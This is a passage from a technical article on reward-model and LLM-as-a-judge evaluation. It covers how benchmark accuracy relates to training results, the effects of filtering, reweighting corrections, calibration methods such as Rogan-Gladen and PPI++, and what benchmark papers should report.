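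The link between benchmark scores and training results was weaker when Tulu 3 was trained with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor training results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to similarly good results, around 60. This held only when the reward model and the model being trained shared a lineage. When the reward model was built from a different post-trained version of Llama, results dropped sharply, and some of the top reward models on the benchmark barely helped. Results were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used in PPO.

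The pattern does not always hold. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Questions of taste have no single correct answer, so this is weak evidence about benchmarks of right and wrong answers.

#### Why accuracy can mislead in training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a reason for the difference. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gaps between scores matters too. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the model being trained is likely to write. The spread of those scores, called the *reward variance*, is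 then low, so they provide little training signal. They prove that the minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance makes this minimum ten times as long.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as ground truth. One artificial reward model ranked answers perfectly but gave them scores that were close together. It improved the trained model more slowly than others that ranked only about two thirds of the model's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with improvement as measured by ArmoRM, while accuracy on the model's own answers correlated at −0.28. The artificial reward model contributes to that negative correlation. Accuracy still mattered, since variance and accuracy combined predicted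 improvement best, at 0.94.

The variance problem would remain even if a benchmark included every question in the exam, because pair accuracy doesn't measure the size of a gap.

#### Matching the prompts and the generator

The evidence is mixed on whether matching a test to the judge's intended use makes it more predictive. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on maths questions predicted best-of-N results on maths with a rank correlation of 0.61, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy in other subjects. With PPO, however, the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was only 0.15. When they built the test from answers by the model they were optimizing, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65. They also found that using more answers per question improved the predictions, which favours testing judges on whole groups of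 answers over single pairs.

Razin and colleagues found more reason to test a reward model on answers from the language model it will train. The reward model they trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model being trained. Reward models like this one were poor at training language models and tended to reward flaws. Which of four public reward models worked best also depended on the language model being trained.

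Shang and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 with the prompts used in training. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and again used ArmoRM as the ground truth. Even on the training prompts, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. For RewardBench 2, they removed the questions with several good answers and relabelled the rest with ArmoRM. Accuracy on these questions predicted improvement less well, and the correlations were negative.

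For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the published figures give rank correlations of about 0.14 on the training prompts and −0.24 on RewardBench 2. With only 13 reward models, neither is clearly different from zero. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the 13 on RewardBench 2, at 39%, yet produced the second-largest improvement in that Llama model. InternLM2-1.8B produced the largest improvement when used to train a small OLMo model but made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model much worse, so no single accuracy score could have predicted both results.

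They also tried a *harm-aware* accuracy, which doesn't count a misranking as an error if the worse answers still score below the average for the model's own output. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were weak.

#### Evidence from a filtered benchmark

Of these studies, only Frick and colleagues' tested a set that passed a mixed-outcome filter with one generator per question. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 8,000 prompts, every reward model scored the same 16 answers. The answer it scored highest became the preferred one in a training pair, and an answer of random rank became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the copies on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs instead of scoring new answers during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a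 public site for comparing models, cast 12,190 blind votes on the resulting models.

The nine trained models received ratings between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Four of the nine rated below the original, but by less than the margin of error. Frick and colleagues report that their benchmark's measures reach a correlation of 0.77 with these ratings. The best predictor was accuracy on the unfiltered, human-preference half of the benchmark. In the filtered half, the average over all subjects also predicted well, and maths was the best single subject.

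The published figures allow a rough check on the filtered half. Across the nine reward models, average pair accuracy correlates with the Arena rating at about 0.6 (95% interval about −0.1 to 0.9). Leaving out the most accurate reward model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation to about 0.3. This is encouraging but limited evidence that filtered pair accuracy predicts training results.

The two halves differ in their prompts, generators and labels as well as in filtering, so the unfiltered half's better results do not count against the filter. The unfiltered half, which tests human preference, also had an advantage because people's votes decided both its labels and the final ratings.

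Comparing only reward models with similar accuracy can also hide a real link between accuracy and training results. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between training results and accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, but the reward models it compared all scored between 73% and 76%. A score that also took account of the reward models' written reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with training results.

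None of these studies isolates the filter's effect from other differences between benchmarks. The original RewardBench does not use the filter, and RewardBench 2 uses a weaker form with many generators. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on preferences with no right or wrong answers. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to score the same reward models twice on the same generator's answers, once with the filter's weights and once with equal weight for every question that can supply a pair. If the argument for best-of-N selection is right, the first score should forecast selection results better when the filter and the selection use the same number of answers per question. The argument does not extend to training with a reward model, where uniform groups also have an effect.

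## How to correct the scores or report them honestly

The mixed-outcome filter changes how much each question counts. Reweighting the questions using the generator's success rates undoes much of the filter's effect on a pair score. It cannot replace questions that had no chance of passing the filter, and it does not show how well a judge grades single answers.

### Reweighting the retained pairs

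A question that had a 23% chance of passing the filter represents about four such questions in the original exam. The correction therefore weights each question's pair by 1/R, where R is the question's probability of passing the filter. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and Miller and colleagues used the same idea to reweight Head Start families.

In the invented exam of easy, middling and hard questions, a filter with five answers keeps about 136, 141 and 57 of them per 1,000. Easy and hard questions get a weight of 4.42 and middling ones 1.07, which restores the original 600, 150 and 250. Judge A's pair accuracy is then

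(600 × 0.85 + 150 × 0.65 + 250 × 0.55) / 1,000 = 0.745,

its accuracy over the whole exam, instead of the benchmark's 0.715.

Unequal weights make the score less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each pair. The 333 pairs here give about the same precision as 255 equally weighted ones. If the easy questions had a success rate of 0.99 instead of 0.95, only 29 of the 600 would remain, each with a weight of about 20, and those 29 pairs would carry 60% of the total weight. The benchmark would then have 227 pairs, with an effective sample size of about 74.

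Questions with a success rate of exactly 0 or 1 can never be selected, so reweighting the selected questions cannot make up for their absence. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on estimating AI performance separately for different subjects or groups, requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. It also warns that you cannot tell from the labels on the selected items whether the selection, or a correction for it, is sound.

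#### Where the success rates come from

The five answers used to filter a question give a poor estimate of its success rate. Of the retained questions with p = 0.95, about 90% have exactly four right answers, because the filter drops questions with five right answers. Their estimated success rate is therefore 0.8, which gives a weight of 1.49 instead of 4.42. Of the retained questions with p = 0.99, 98% have exactly four right answers. Weights based on the original five answers would raise judge A's score only from 0.715 to 0.719.

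Benchmark builders therefore need fresh answers to estimate the success rates. Even with 32 fresh answers, the generator has a 19% chance of getting a question with p = 0.95 right every time, which gives an estimated success rate of 1 and an infinite weight. A safer method is to group all the source questions, including the discarded ones, by their fresh results, and then weight the retained questions so that each group's share of the score equals its share of the source questions.

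*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) partly corrected a similar selection problem. It rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles and dropped the rewrites that failed a check on their meaning, which left each style with a different set of prompts. To compensate, it sorted the original prompts into ten groups by the tested models' average score and restored each group to its original share. This corrects for differences between groups, but within a group the prompts most likely to be kept still count too much.

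Weighting can leave most of the bias in place if the weights miss an important factor. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examined the effect of testing the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning only on problems the model solved. The faithfulness score was 0.507 on all problems and about 0.58 on the solved ones. Weighting each solved problem by the inverse of its chance of being solved, as estimated from its number of steps, lowered the score to 0.564, which closed only 23% of the gap. A more flexible version lowered it to 0.555, which closed 34%.

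The cause was probably that the number of steps captured only part of the connection between solving a problem and reasoning faithfully about it. No weight exceeded 3.83, so extreme weights were not the cause. In a judge benchmark, p and k exactly determine a question's chance of passing, so the main difficulty is estimating p.

#### Label errors get the largest weights

Reweighting can seriously distort scores if the builders have not checked the labels first. In the earlier invented example of marking errors, the program wrongly failed 1% of correct answers, and about 20% of the retained pairs contained two correct answers. The questions behind those pairs appear to have a success rate of 0.99, so each gets a weight of about 20. After reweighting, these pairs make up 82% of the total weight, and the score of an otherwise perfect judge falls from 90% to 59%.

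Builders who are still collecting answers can avoid weights by sampling each question until it has produced both a right and a wrong answer. On average this takes

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

answers, which is 20 at p = 0.95 and 100 at p = 0.99. The invented exam would need about 17.5 answers per question. Builders would have to set a limit, since some questions never produce both, and marking errors would again accumulate. With a limit of 100 answers, a program that wrongly fails 1% of correct answers would create a false pair from 63% of the questions that the generator always gets right.

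### Including questions that cannot supply a pair

Questions that the generator always answers correctly can still test a judge that grades answers one at a time. They give the judge's true positive rate on that kind of question. Questions that the generator always answers wrongly contribute to the judge's true negative rate.

Benchmark papers should report the two rates separately for several ranges of success rate, including 0 and 1, so that readers can weight them to match their own mix of questions. For example, the invented judge from earlier accepts 98% of right answers to easy questions, 90% to medium ones and 75% to hard ones. Its true positive rate is 97% on the mostly easy exam and 89% on an exam with 80% hard questions, whereas the filtered benchmark gives a single figure of 91%.

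The breakdown by difficulty matters most for true positive rates, which Zhou and colleagues found rise steadily as problems get easier. Right answers to hard questions also take the most sampling to collect. At a success rate of 0.05, a generator has to produce about 2,000 answers to get 100 right ones.

True negative rates depend more on which model wrote the answers, so the benchmark needs several generators of different strength, with separate results for each. An average would depend on how many wrong answers each generator supplied. A developer with a strong model needs the rate for strong generators, whose mistakes are the hardest to catch.

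Papers also need to state how the judge gave its verdicts. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues prompted language-model judges either to pick the best of four answers or to rate a single answer from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several answers the same rating. The paper reported whichever method scored higher for each judge, but a developer who plans to rate answers singly needs the score from that method, even if it is lower.

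#### The Ties subset

The RewardBench 2 questions with several correct answers form a section called Ties, which the researchers wrote by hand with some help from AI models. A reward model gets credit for accuracy only if it scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one. The rest of the score comes from the gap comparison described earlier.

Suppose a reward model scores answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow, and gives "red" 9, "green" 5 and "brown" 4. It passes the accuracy test, but the gap between the two equally good answers is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on those scores would push a language model towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

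The Ties section measures something that the other sections partly miss. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has a higher average over the whole benchmark than QRM-Gemma-2-27B (78.4 to 76.7) but a much lower Ties score (72.9 to 83.2). Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B on two sets of preference data. The best model scored 62.4 on Ties with one set, 56.0 with the other and 87.6 with both, while its average over all sections rose by only about nine points.

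Ties is still only a partial solution. Every question in it has both right and wrong answers. The scoring compares answers to the same question, so it does not test whether one acceptance threshold works across questions. Builders could add a similar test for groups of equally wrong answers, which a good reward model would give similarly low scores.

### Correcting a judge's estimate of accuracy

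The share of answers that a judge accepts is, as explained earlier, a biased estimate of a model's accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

estimated accuracy = (share accepted + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.7 accepts 75% of a model's answers, J is 0.5 and the model's estimated accuracy is (0.75 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5, or 90%.

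This correction requires both J and TNR. By the earlier coin-flip calculation, J is twice the pair accuracy minus one, but TNR cannot be computed from a pair score.

#### Calibrating on filtered pairs

Developers estimate the two rates on a *calibration set*, answers that people or a program have already marked. The judge's rates on a mixed-outcome benchmark can differ from its rates in use, so such a benchmark may be a poor calibration set even if it is convenient.

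Suppose a developer gets rates of 0.7 and 0.7 from filtered pairs, while the judge's actual rates on the new answers are 0.9 and 0.6. If 80% of those answers are right, the judge accepts

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

of them. The uncorrected share happens to be exactly right. The corrected estimate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.40 = 1.25, an impossible accuracy of 125%. A program that cuts estimates off at 1 would report 100% and hide the problem. If only half of the answers were right, the estimate would be 87.5%, which is just as badly wrong but looks plausible.

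These rates are deliberately extreme. A milder case is the judge whose true positive rate is 97% over the invented exam and 91% on the benchmark, assuming it rejects 70% of wrong answers in both. The generator's true accuracy is 66%, and the judge accepts 74% of its answers. Correcting that 74% with the benchmark's rates gives 72%, which is closer to the truth but still six points too high.

#### When calibration transfers

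In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can use a calibration set from one source to correct results from another if the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones at the same rates in both. The share of right answers can differ. In their simulations, the estimate stayed unbiased when the calibration set had between 25% and 75% right answers and the test set had 50%. A pair benchmark's even split of right and wrong answers therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but its unusual mix of questions can, because the judge's rates may be different on other questions.

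The split does matter for some other methods. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures how far the judge's acceptance rate differs from the true accuracy on the calibration set, then subtracts that difference from the acceptance rate on the test set. The judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.7 accepts 55% of answers in a balanced calibration set, so PPI subtracts five points. If 90% of the test answers are right, the judge accepts 75%, and PPI gives 70% while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 90%.

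Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's rates may change with the length, style or type of answer. They suggest estimating the rates within each group, correcting each group's result and then combining the corrected results. A judge benchmark could group questions by difficulty, but a developer without an answer key would have to estimate the difficulty of each new question. This may be practical, because Zhou and colleagues found that their main results held when they measured difficulty without labels.

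A pair benchmark also has the wrong proportions for precise calibration, because it contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When most test answers are right, the estimate depends mainly on the judge's true positive rate, so the calibration set should contain more right answers than wrong ones. For example, if the set has 100 of each, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.7, and the model is right 66% of the time, the margin of error is at least about ±12 points, however many test answers the judge grades.

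It may be better to have people mark a sample of the test answers and skip the judge. Lee and colleagues compared this with correcting a judge's scores, using the same number of human labels for each. If a judge's two rates are equal, their formula implies that both must be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition for beating human labels alone, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

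#### Precision and its price

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that Rogan-Gladen is the least precise of the main corrections when the calibration set is a random sample of the test data. PPI is more precise, and PPI++, which adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge, is more precise still. When the judge is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, while Rogan-Gladen divides by a J close to zero, which magnifies errors in the estimated rates.

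One test used three match-ups from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 human votes each, and set aside 10% of the votes for calibration. PPI++ gave 90% intervals for the win rate that were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which rules out very little because a win rate can only be between 0 and 1.

That advantage depends on having a random calibration sample. Filtered pairs are not random, so a developer who has only those cannot get PPI++'s precision by changing the formula. A few dozen randomly chosen answers marked by people would be a better calibration sample than hundreds of benchmark pairs. Chen and colleagues leave error rates that vary with difficulty to future work, but they outline an extension that divides by each item's chance of receiving a human label, much as the benchmark correction divides by retention probability.

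#### Rates that differ between generators

Reusing one calibration set for several generators saves human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

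On the biology questions, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows J for each generator, followed by estimates of Gemma's lead, also in percentage points.

| Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | PPI++, calibrated on each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
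| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Both judges wrongly put Qwen ahead, and the shared calibration made the error much larger. Its 95% intervals excluded zero, so readers would have had good reason to believe the wrong result. Most of the difference in J came from true positive rates. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Rogan-Gladen, calibrated separately for each model, avoided a confident error, but its intervals were more than 90 points wide.

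Fiedler derives the error that borrowed rates cause. If the true accuracy is θ, the bias is

(θ × ΔTPR − (1 − θ) × ΔTNR) / J,

where each Δ is the actual rate minus the borrowed one and J comes from the borrowed rates. For the impossible estimate of 125%, this gives (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.4, or 45 points. A small mismatch can therefore cause a large bias when J is low.

Shared calibration can mislead even when J looks similar for both generators. On the maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were within the margin of error, but shared calibration still gave Qwen statistically significant leads of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Fiedler tested two small generators and two judges, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models. The results are still good evidence against applying rates measured on GPT-4o's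 answers in JudgeBench to another generator without checking that they hold.

### What a benchmark paper should report

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) is an example of how to describe a filtered population clearly. Lu asks whether signals inside a language model that seem to track correct answers actually track the model's own opinion of its answers. Four models answered each question eight times, and Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Lu then drew one right and one wrong answer from each of these questions and kept the pair only if the model gave a confident verdict on both.

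The supplement lists how many items remained at each stage. These are the figures for two of the models.

| Model and subject | Source items | Both right and wrong answers | Confident verdicts on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 5,549 | 2,703 | 2,307 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film actors | 17,856 | 1,101 | 912 |
| OLMo-3-7B, maths | 5,549 | 1,584 | 362 |
| OLMo-3-7B, film actors | 17,856 | 1,093 | 508 |

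Lu states that the results apply only to questions that pass both filters and do not estimate how often the model's opinion conflicts with the truth in ordinary output. This is because only between about 3% and 42% of source questions pass both filters, as the table shows.

A report of the lost questions would be more useful if it divided them into those the model always got right and those it always got wrong. The 5,549 maths questions had also been filtered earlier, from a pool of 16,700. Lu removed questions that a smaller model solved in all eight attempts and those that drew the longest answers.

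Lu also tested whether arbitrary choices in building the set affected the findings. A second random draw of pairs for Qwen2.5-7B changed at least one answer in 90% of the maths pairs and 59% of the film pairs. The main effect barely changed in one direction of the test (0.450 to 0.448) and fell from 0.302 to 0.249 in the other. Removing film questions with more than one listed actor changed no result by more than 0.03. Calculating the models' confidence differently changed no labels.

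These checks support the findings within the filtered population but can't show whether they hold outside it. Lu also notes that the main confidence intervals account for variation from the choice of questions, but not from sampling new answers or drawing new pairs. Judge benchmarks have the same sources of error, and their builders could run the same checks.

For a mixed-outcome benchmark, a paper should report at least the following:

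- The generator, its prompt and sampling settings, the number of answers per question (k), and any extra limits on the share of right answers.
- For each source dataset, how many questions had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k right answers, including the questions that the filter removed.
- Success rates estimated from fresh answers, for a random sample of the discarded questions as well as for the retained ones.
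- How the builders checked the labels, how often the marking program made each kind of error, and how many retained pairs a manual check found faulty.
- The intended use, such as best-of-N selection with a stated N, and any uses for which the score is unsuitable.
- The estimand in one sentence, including the weight of each question and the treatment of ties and changed verdicts.
- The score with the filter's weights and with equal weights, and what sources of error the confidence intervals cover.

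If the judge also grades single answers, Fiedler recommends reporting both rates and J with confidence intervals and, when comparing models, the difference in J between them.

The counts of right answers take up little space. For 1,000 questions from the invented exam with k = 5, the numbers of questions with zero to five right answers would be 198, 74, 53, 60, 146 and 469. A reader could work out from these that the generator was right 66% of the time, and that the filter removed more than twice as many easy questions as hard ones. Tan and colleagues marked five answers to each of JudgeBench's 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, so they could publish the equivalent six counts for GPT-4o without running the model again.
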